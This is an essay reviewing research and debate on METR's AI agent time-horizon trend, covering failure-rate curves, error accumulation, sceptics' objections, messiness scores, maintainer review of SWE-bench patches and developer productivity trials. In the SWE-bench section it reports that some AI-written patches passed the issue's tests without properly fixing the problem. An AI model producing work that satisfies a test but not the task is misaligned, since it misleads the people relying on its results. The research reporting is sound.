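Hamilton (2026) fitted the next simplest curve, the Weibull, which adds a number k that sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and 0.37 for METR's human testers. These results persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do better than the half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

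A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve as an agent that stops making mistakes after a while. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It will pass 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. The second hour seems much safer than the first, but only because most of the two-hour tasks it passes are easy ones. Within each task, the failure rate is constant. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. However precisely METR measures its curve, a logistic or Weibull shape cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

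If an agent's failures were mostly bad luck, it would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that under the straight-line model, which treats attempts as independent, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts at the same task should be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Zhao used this agreement between attempts to separate differences among tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task, and found no sign that the rate falls as a task goes on. For some leading models it seemed to rise. I would not rely on that apparent rise, because it disappeared on the newer suite when Zhao kept only the tasks with human timings.

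### Counting errors step by step

METR's results show only whether an agent finished. To see errors accumulate, researchers need tasks where they can check every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built one that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

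If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it finishes t steps with probability p^t. Its 50% horizon in steps is ln(0.5)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, the horizon is 69 steps; at 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon but adds only half a percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. This is one way horizons could keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests level off.

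In the experiment, the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as they went on. Most were almost perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Sinha and colleagues suspected two causes, the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they rewrote the history so that it contained either no errors or a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct history but still did worse after a faulty one.

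Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more steps in one go. At a success rate of at least 80%, large models that answered directly managed at most six additions. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176.

GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. A person who needs five seconds for each look-up and addition would take about three hours to do 2,176 steps, while METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon on software tasks at 25 minutes. So accumulated slips in executing a known plan can't be the main reason GPT-5 failed METR's longer tasks. Those tasks must have included particular steps the model couldn't do, or required a plan it couldn't find. The comparison is rough, because adding numbers is unusually uniform work and can partly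 be done in parallel. Real agents can also notice and undo mistakes, which earns no credit in this test.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a larger study, collected 10,664 runs and fitted several curves to each combination of model and task type. Geometric decay, which is Ord's constant-rate decay counted in steps, fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations. The other eight had a threshold or a cliff, where strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

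Zhao's experiments cast doubt on an assumption shared by all of these survival models, that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next, with the 24-step chain identical to the first half of the 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap at 48 and 96 steps. If agents' software tasks behave like this, a two-day job is harder than two one-day jobs in a row, because the agent is already more likely to fail during the first day.

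### Very high reliability

The choice of curve matters most for people who need an agent to succeed nearly every time. A model with a one-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds on the half-life curve, 36 seconds on the logistic curve, and 3 seconds on a Weibull with k = 0.6. Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the logistic and Weibull fits at 99%, and says the data don't show which to prefer. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven of the 14 models better.

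More runs on the existing tasks would not be enough to measure a 99% horizon. In METR's note, Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about once in 20 tries, so even a perfect score would be only just convincing evidence of a lower failure rate. METR's whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks, spread from one second to 30 hours. The tasks also have to differ from each other, or the suite may miss the kind that the agent would fail in use.

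Label noise is the other obstacle. Some tasks have a broken scoring program or misleading instructions, so a correct solution fails. If that happens in 2% of tasks, no model can score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same flaw has little effect on the 50% horizon.

METR takes the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on hard tasks also affect the end that describes easy tasks. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at tasks it usually fails. Kwa would prefer a spline, but says the suite has too few tasks to fit one for each model.

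### The human testers' own horizon

People don't pass every task either. Ord used the success curve in the original paper to estimate that METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. So on a one-hour task, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success, the professionals METR had hired were only somewhat more likely to succeed. GPT-5 and the leading models since then have had longer horizons than the testers.

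This does not prove that those models are better engineers. Kwa says that testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which is why METR leaves their failures out when it calculates task lengths. A contractor who gives up out of boredom, for example, lowers the human horizon. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that a 50% horizon compares the model with a person who always succeeds.

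People also held up better on the longest tasks. A constant half-life of an hour and a half would give them a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but the testers were still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6% instead of 0.4%, which is an arithmetic slip.) People may be better than models at recovering from mistakes, or the group may have included some very good people, who would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

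### What METR still defends

Kwa regards the long-run slope, rather than any single model's horizon, as the most important result, and most of these problems have little effect on it. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, or one every 5.8 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only six hours, there would be one fewer doubling, and the average would be 6.3 months. The choice of curve makes little difference to the slope for the same reason.

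The estimate of the recent speed-up is more sensitive to error because it covers fewer doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 came out about a year apart, and halving the newer model's horizon lengthens the doubling time between them from a little over three months to about four and a half. Kwa also relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its estimates of the longest tasks are consistently too high or too low.

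Forecasts depend even more on assumptions. Moss fitted four growth curves to the models on the January 2026 suite, including a steady exponential and one that keeps speeding up, and all four matched the past equally well. Moss then used the curves to predict when models would reach a horizon of 125 years, a level taken from forecasts of fully automated coding. The average date was July 2032 for the steady exponential and December 2029 for the accelerating curve. Kwa replied that results from older models, back to GPT-2, probably support the steady exponential or something only slightly faster. When Moss added those models, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

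## Why a steady trend may not carry over to real problems

METR's trend line could be accurate without settling whether AI can do an hour's worth of thinking on most questions that matter in practice. The sceptics have not set out their case step by step, but their posts and comments add up to roughly this argument:

1. On METR's tasks, the best models' 50% horizon has grown exponentially.
2. The time a task takes people is only one of the things that make it hard, so a model that can do one kind of one-hour task may fail at another kind.
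3. Somebody decided beforehand what would count as success on each of METR's tasks. Many important questions have no such standard.
4. A known standard makes a task easier and lets developers train models on tasks like it, so METR's results overstate what models can do elsewhere.
5. The amount of overstatement may change as models improve, so horizons elsewhere may not grow at the same rate.

Even if the first four claims are true, horizons on real problems could still double every four months, starting from a lower level. Only the fifth claim is a reason to doubt the growth rate.

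### Wyeth's three objections

Wyeth's three objections are to what other people inferred from the plot, not to the measurements. In the post, Wyeth calls for more data points and writes that the plot was one of the few things in two years that had shifted their view towards expecting AGI sooner.

The first reason is that the trend line has few data points. Wyeth thought this was probably the most serious problem but discussed it only briefly. It has become less serious since then because the longest time horizon has grown about fortyfold, faster than the original trend. But more data on the same kind of task still can't show whether the trend holds for other kinds.

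The second objection is about dates. The 2025 paper's simple extrapolation reached a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Wyeth thinks inventing an important new idea takes at least a month, and possibly as long as a doctoral thesis, so on that view the trend suggested human-level AI between mid-2030 and 2040. That was a fair answer to anyone who claimed the trend alone implied AGI before 2030.

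But that forecast depended on the slower doubling time. At the pace of late 2026, models would reach a one-month task horizon around mid-2027. If a thesis takes four years of full-time work, or about 8,000 hours, they would reach that length in early 2029. The same reasoning now gives much earlier dates, but they are only meaningful if horizons that long are.

Some forecasters expected AGI sooner than the trend line implied because AI systems that write code would speed up AI research. Wyeth replied that this forecast no longer relied on extrapolating a straight line, and that the line already reflected whatever help programmers had been getting from AI. Wyeth also called the argument circular because it assumes that rapid trial and error with current methods leads to AGI. A commenter answered that about five years of such research had produced machines that can talk and write programs. This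 is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how much more the method can achieve.

In METR's limitations note (2026), Kwa sees a good argument that growth in time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AGI would have no upper limit on its horizon. But forecasts that rely on this are fragile. In one well-known model, changing the assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling gets can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

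Wyeth was least sure of the third objection, that the plot joins two different kinds of system. Older language models mostly answered directly, while newer reasoning models first work through a problem at length, which Wyeth described as a form of search. The older models seemed to have stalled at tasks of a few minutes in 2023. If the plot includes systems that search, it could also include the chess and Go programs that beat people at long games years ago, and the line would be much flatter. Wyeth admitted that there were good reasons to leave those programs out, since the plot is about software tasks and reasoning models are far more general.

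The claim of a stall was also doubtful. A commenter pointed out that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of them a reasoning model, had horizons of 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. But the choice of tasks matters a lot. Another commenter remembered an interview with someone who was making good money from books written by GPT-3. If a book only had to sell, rather than be good, to count as a success, this very early model would have been far above the trend line, because a book can take a person months to write.

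None of the three objections is directly about the hour of thinking, but the third comes close. Suppose a model attempts 100 software tasks and 100 planning questions, each of which takes a person an hour. It passes 50 of the software tasks and 5 of the planning questions. A chart of the software results would show a one-hour horizon however many planning questions the model passed. The chart supports a claim about "an hour of thinking on most questions" only if the software tasks are a fair sample of those questions, or if tasks of equal length are equally hard for AI, and an exponential fit to the software results is not evidence for either assumption.

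Wyeth said in the comments that novel insights from AI would be the main thing to change their mind, and that METR's results holding up would also change it. The results have held up, and models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so the 2026 retraction is consistent with those comments.

### Whether time measures difficulty

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl questions the use of time horizons to measure AI agency and suggests checking any such measure against people first. Isaac Newton and James Watt were extraordinarily productive, but Scholl can't think of a sense in which this was due to the "time horizon" of their minds.

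Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. If time measured difficulty, Amundsen's achievement would be three-fifths as hard as Shannon's, which doesn't seem to mean anything. Scholl argues that tasks are hard in different ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes enormous physical effort, factoring the first trillion digits of π takes enormous computation, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine would take extraordinary skill with people. The problem remains even within software engineering, which includes both making a web page and inventing the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

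One reply is that some of these examples are the wrong kind of task. A commenter on Scholl's essay noted that the digging and the factoring take a long time because they are repetitive, whereas persuading somebody means trying an approach, learning from the failure and revising one's picture of the person. For tasks like persuasion, time is a better guide to how hard the task is. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand possible three-step plans and a million six-step plans, so a longer task demands much better judgment about which plans to ignore. METR also tries to exclude long tasks that are just many short ones added together.

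This makes time a reasonable measure for comparing similar tasks, but not for comparing an hour of debugging with an hour of persuasion. Even within METR's suite, a model often passes every attempt at one task and fails every attempt at another of about the same length. METR also mentions that length may not matter at all on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with models' success, though price should roughly follow the hours of work. Kwa doesn't know why. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, the fitted curve is flat, and the model has no meaningful horizon on those jobs.

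Another reply to Scholl is that AI minds may not vary along the same dimensions as human ones. Working memory limits much of what people can do, so it predicts their general ability well. Among aliens with vastly larger working memories, differences in memory would hardly matter, because something else would limit what they could do. Similarly, a measure that fails to distinguish Newton from his neighbours might still rank AI models well.

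Scholl agreed that AI minds may need other measures, but said that nobody knows which, and that people are still the main evidence about capable agents. The alien example does defeat the Newton test, but it also creates a problem for METR, because if different things limit people and AI, there is less reason to expect tasks that take people longer to be harder for AI.

The most direct reply is that METR's trend doesn't need a theory. One commenter argued that somebody could have written Scholl's essay about scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers train larger models on more data. No basic principle guaranteed that better text prediction would go along with better performance on a very wide range of tasks, but it did. METR's paper likewise reports a regularity and checks how robust it is, without claiming to explain it.

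Scholl accepts that a strange proxy can be useful. Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, predicts performance on many things that look nothing like it. But Scholl thinks there is more evidence for scaling laws than for the horizon trend, and that even scaling laws have unclear implications for when particular abilities will arrive.

The scaling-law reply has held up well for METR's own kind of task, where growth continued without anyone having a theory of it. It gives weaker support for extending the trend to other work. Researchers learned that better text prediction goes along with other abilities by testing those abilities, and horizons need the same kind of test on other work. A METR follow-up began this testing and found growth in several other domains, though the horizons differed enormously. One commenter under Scholl's essay counted the follow-up as perhaps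 two-to-one evidence that the approach works across domains. But the same commenter thought we could learn "approximately nothing" from all this work about current performance on the abilities they cared about, such as inventing new science.

### Problems with a known standard of success

Scholl's other argument is about "benchmarkable" problems, which are essentially checkable tasks. Whoever writes a test for one must already know what a solution would look like, and can often measure partial progress too. But if a shop is gradually losing its regular customers, the owner may spend most of an hour just working out what the problem is.

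Scholl thinks benchmarkable problems tend to be easier because their solutions are usually closer to what people already know. Famous open problems in mathematics are among the exceptions, because they have exact criteria but are extremely hard. Scholl suspects they are famous partly because they are easy to state precisely.

This part of the argument, that clear standards make the horizon overstate AI's ability, holds only if those standards help AI more than they help people. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. If a clear standard made a task easier for humans and AI by the same amount, the task's human time would also be shorter, and the horizon would be no higher.

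Training is the main reason to think that gradable tasks overestimate real-world performance. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Companies can do this with any task that a program can grade. METR acknowledges that to make gradable tasks that didn't overestimate real-world performance at all, it would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which is hard.

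Even a modest supply of such problems can have an effect. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant noted that training on sets of 15,000 to 120,000 problems was enough for other models to roughly match OpenAI's o3-mini on benchmarks.

METR also describes a possible selection effect. Like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. This is sensible, because a test that every model fails would reveal nothing. But tasks that nobody expects AI to manage soon are then less likely to be in the suite, even if people face similar tasks every day.

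A former METR employee commented under Scholl's essay that METR's staff know these objections well and often publish caveats about them. Another commenter answered that knowing about a problem doesn't remove it.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On these tasks an agent can write its own tests and keep improving its work until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. A clear standard therefore helps while the agent is working as well as in training.

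This supports Scholl's view that checkable tasks make AI look better than it is, but it complicates the comparison with METR. Redwood Research sorts tasks into three groups: those an agent can easily check for itself, those only its developers can readily score, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It thinks performance drops most between the first group and the second. METR's suite includes many tasks that are harder for the agent to check or to improve bit by bit. If the estimate is right, METR's results already exclude part of the advantage Scholl describes, and the remaining drop to hard-to-check work may be much less than twentyfold. The figures are rough because they come mainly from one researcher's experience with agents and a few large projects.

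### Fixed and growing gaps

If METR's horizons are too long for real problems by a constant factor, horizons on real problems would grow at the same rate but with a delay. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the factor. With a factor of 16 and a doubling time of four months, AI would reach any given horizon on real problems 16 months after reaching it on METR's tasks.

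If the factor grows, the delay grows too. METR's best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, doubling roughly every 3.8 months. Suppose the horizon on judgment tasks was four minutes in March 2025, an invented figure that is one-fifteenth of METR's. The table shows what happens if that ratio stays fixed, and if the horizon on judgment tasks instead doubles only every seven months.

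| | March 2025 | November 2026 | November 2027, at the same rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks | 1 h | 40 h | about 360 h |
| Judgment tasks, fixed ratio of 15 | 4 min | 2 h 40 min | about 24 h |
| Judgment tasks, doubling every 7 months | 4 min | 29 min | about 1 h 35 min |

Suppose a sceptic said in early 2025 that AI couldn't do an hour of thinking on judgment tasks. With a fixed ratio, the sceptic was right at the time but has been wrong since about the middle of 2026. With the slower doubling time, the sceptic is still right and will be until about mid-2027. In that case, the ratio grows from 15 to 83 by November 2026 and to almost 230 a year later. Anyone who used the fixed ratio to plan for late 2027 would expect about three working days' worth of judgment from a model that could manage an hour and a half.

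In spring 2025 Kwa, a main author on METR's paper, guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on, but would keep to the older seven-month pace on more realistic tasks. Kwa therefore expected the gap between the two kinds of task to grow. The prediction about well-defined tasks has turned out well.

Commenters who disagreed with Scholl and defended a constant gap cited METR's messiness scores, which count how many of 16 features of real work a task has, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models improved at similar rates on METR's more and less messy tasks. But the longer tasks in the original suite averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result is therefore evidence for a constant gap among fairly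 tidy tasks, but it doesn't extend to the messier work that sceptics have in mind.

Redwood Research, by contrast, reports that AI's judgment is poor in many domains and is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. It tentatively suggests this is because judgment comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It guesses that progress in pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If horizons on judgment tasks grew two to three times more slowly than METR's, they would double every 8 to 11 months. But it also found that the much smaller gap between METR's suite and ordinary tasks inside AI companies was not growing quickly, and it thought pretraining progress might speed up in 2026.

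A commenter on Scholl's essay calculated horizons for software tasks that involve more surrounding code and saw early signs that growth was tapering off. Another commenter suspected that this was noise, and the first agreed that was very possible.

A gap can also grow because many real tasks combine checkable work with judgment. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent both writes a working program and chooses the right thing to build. If it manages the programming 95% of the time and the choice 20% of the time, independently, it completes 19% of such projects. Raising the programming rate to 99% brings that to 19.8%. A benchmark that tests only programming would show failures falling by four-fifths, even though the share of projects completed rose by less than one percentage point.

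### What each side predicts

These positions lead to different predictions about tasks outside METR's suite. The table compares the view that the trend carries over, apart from a fixed gap, with the view that models improve fastest where somebody can check the answer.

| Test | Fixed gap | Growing gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts judge work that has already passed automatic tests | They reject some of it, but horizons under both standards grow at the same rate | Horizons under the experts' standard grow more slowly |
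| Judgment tasks and checkable tasks of equal human length | Models do worse on judgment tasks, by a stable factor in task length | Models do worse on judgment tasks, by a factor that increases with newer models |
| Projects that need both programming and good choices | Horizons grow about as fast as on METR's tasks | Progress slows as poor choices come to cause most of the failures |
| Very hard problems with exact criteria | Progress as models' horizons lengthen | Progress that can run far ahead of ordinary judgment |

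The last row matters because a spectacular result can seem to refute the sceptics when it doesn't. Scholl's argument is consistent with AI solving extremely hard problems if it can check its answers. A proof of an old conjecture is therefore evidence against the claim that models never have new ideas, but not against the claim that they do best where success is easy to recognize.

If Scholl is right to doubt time as a unit, human time should be a poor guide to which tasks a model fails, except within a narrow group of similar tasks. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the gap grows. If researchers timed people on a broad mixture of work and found that models' success fell smoothly with task length, at about the same lengths for each kind of work, that would be strong evidence against Scholl.

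A single low score on realistic work can't show whether the gap between benchmark and realistic performance is fixed or growing, since either would produce a low score. Researchers would need to give successive models the same realistic tasks, score them by the same standard, and compare the growth in task length with METR's over the same months. If the ratio of METR's task lengths to the realistic ones held steady or shrank over several generations of models, that would weaken the sceptics' case for a growing gap. If the ratio kept rising, METR's doubling time would be the wrong number to use for real problems, even if the trend on METR's own tasks stayed steady.

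## Software work in real repositories

Changing code in an existing project is more like METR's tasks than any other real work is, so if time horizons carry over anywhere, they should carry over here. The main difference is that a project's maintainers, who look after its code and decide which changes go in, have context that METR's contractors lack. They also have standards that test programs don't check.

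### Sixteen kinds of mess

The messiness scores that Kwa and colleagues gave their tasks of a minute or longer count these 16 features, which they expected to make real tasks harder for AI:

| Kind of difficulty | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Setting | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; it has an unusual twist; the environment changes even if the agent does nothing |
| Mistakes | The task uses up a limited resource; the agent can't easily return to the starting point; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
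| Feedback | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer; it can't easily tell which effects it caused; it has to go and find information |
| Scoring | A person does some of the scoring; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the result has to be useful, beyond meeting the literal instructions |
| Others | Opponents exploit weak play; the agent has to coordinate with others in real time |
| The agent itself | The agent has to modify itself or build itself a tool; it has to make itself better at tasks in general |

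The refund fault in the invented shop would score several points because it comes from real life, orders keep arriving while the agent works, and a careless fix could pay out money the owner never gets back.

Models did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length alone would predict. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on messy tasks.

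*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's article in the AI publication Transformer, focuses more on the models' success rates than on the trend. None of the models METR had tested passed 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR accepts that messier tasks are more like real engineering work.

Both readings can be correct, because a constant gap would produce this pattern. Witkin is right that a headline figure of one hour is a poor guide to messy tasks. However, the 30% figure partly reflects length, since messier tasks tend to be longer. If success on messy tasks under an hour long rose by 40 percentage points, the best models must have been passing at least 40% of them.

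The scores are also rough. METR picked features that it thought would trouble the models of the time, so the scores may predict the failures of later models less well. Kwa and colleagues found one case where mess helped. They took a task of finding a fact in a folder of research papers and gave the files meaningless names. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, which makes the new version about twice as long on METR's scale, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", so o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the file said "ARA report", and guessed. Without that hint, it searched more broadly.

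### Issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues also tried three models, GPT-4o, o1 and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on five issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from one of the repositories where METR keeps its own code. METR's staff had to do this work anyway, and nobody had chosen the issues because they were easy to score. Maintainers graded each solution by hand as they would a colleague's, from 0 if it needed fundamental rework to 1 if they could merge it (add it to the project) unchanged.

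METR also gave some of the issues to its outside contractors:

| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Best model's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue 1: fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.88 |
| Issue 8: change a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 |
| Issue 11: write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 |

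The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the one who attempted issue 8 scored only 0.25 after nearly two hours.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. For example, issue 11 took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. With a time horizon of 39 minutes, o1 should nearly always complete a five-minute job and usually fail a 93-minute one. None of the three models ever completed issue 11.

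But the models and the contractors had trouble for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" The models knew the tools but struggled with the amount of surrounding code. The match between the models' results and the contractors' times could therefore be partly a coincidence, especially with so few jobs, and might not last as models get better at handling large projects.

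Witkin treats the gap between contractors and maintainers as near-proof that METR's human times are too long. METR takes it as a sign that horizons correspond to a newcomer's work, in line with its comparison to a new hire. They disagree mainly about which humans should set the baseline.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), and a program runs tests to see whether it works. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days for models up to the end of 2024, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. This is only weak evidence that the trend carries over, because the time labels were unreliable. Four fixes labelled "under 15 minutes" took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Labels that are too short for easy tasks make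 early models look worse than they were, which exaggerates the growth rate.

In March 2026 METR published a test of whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass the benchmark. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and had them review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers either accepted a patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch.

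Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model scores 50% if reviewers accept 34% of its patches.

Even with this allowance, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when scored by the test program.

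Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, for instance wordy or written in a way that didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the project, or passed the issue's tests without properly fixing the problem. With newer Anthropic models, the reasons for rejection mostly became less serious. Claude Opus 4 didn't have many more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

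METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. But METR asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents, and the jobs were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

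METR also worked out what happens to the 50% horizon when maintainers decide what counts as a success:

| Model | Horizon with automatic tests | Horizon with maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR is confident that the drop is large, but not about the exact numbers. Most SWE-bench tasks have similar lengths, so METR had to extend the curve well beyond the data to find the 50% point. The maintainers' strictness probably accounts for part of the drop. METR seems to have fitted these horizons to the maintainers' raw decisions, without the allowance for human patches. By that standard, even code that the projects had already merged would fail a third of the time.

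These results support the sceptics' claim that horizons are shorter when experts judge the work, but they don't show whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, which is consistent with a growing gap. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best of their time, and in scikit-learn the difference was reversed. The estimated difference in horizon doubling times is so uncertain that METR itself says it is hard to take seriously. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

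Code review has become a problem inside companies too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. This fits what the maintainers told METR, which is that a patch that passes its tests often still needs work from someone who knows the project.

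### Developers timed with and without AI

A patch that needs more work can still save time. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure how long developers take when they can use AI however they like.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run at METR. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

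The jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of 38% and economists 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Earlier experiments had mostly found the opposite. In two that Becker and colleagues cite, AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server from scratch. Someone new to a project can gain a lot from a tool that can apply common programming methods. The developers in METR's trial already knew those methods and their own code, so they had less to gain. Their two-hour tasks would probably have taken METR's contractors much longer, which would put those tasks well beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon.

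The 19% figure is now out of date. One participant, who works on the code behind LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had improved strikingly since February 2025. This developer found a slowdown believable for that time, but much less so for a few months later.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

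METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any single task took.

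Most of these problems hide time savings, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, though it is hard to say by how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), used assumptions that deliberately favoured AI and got a speedup of 20%, compared with 6% in the raw results. But nobody can recover the time saved on tasks that developers never submitted.

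METR has since tried other methods, which give much larger estimates of the gains from AI. In its survey from early 2026, 349 technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work, reported the smallest gains of any group.

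A researcher at METR had a language model read 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with the coding agent Claude Code and estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The colleagues' estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the real gains are substantially lower. Another reason for caution is that the "experienced engineer" may not know METR's code.

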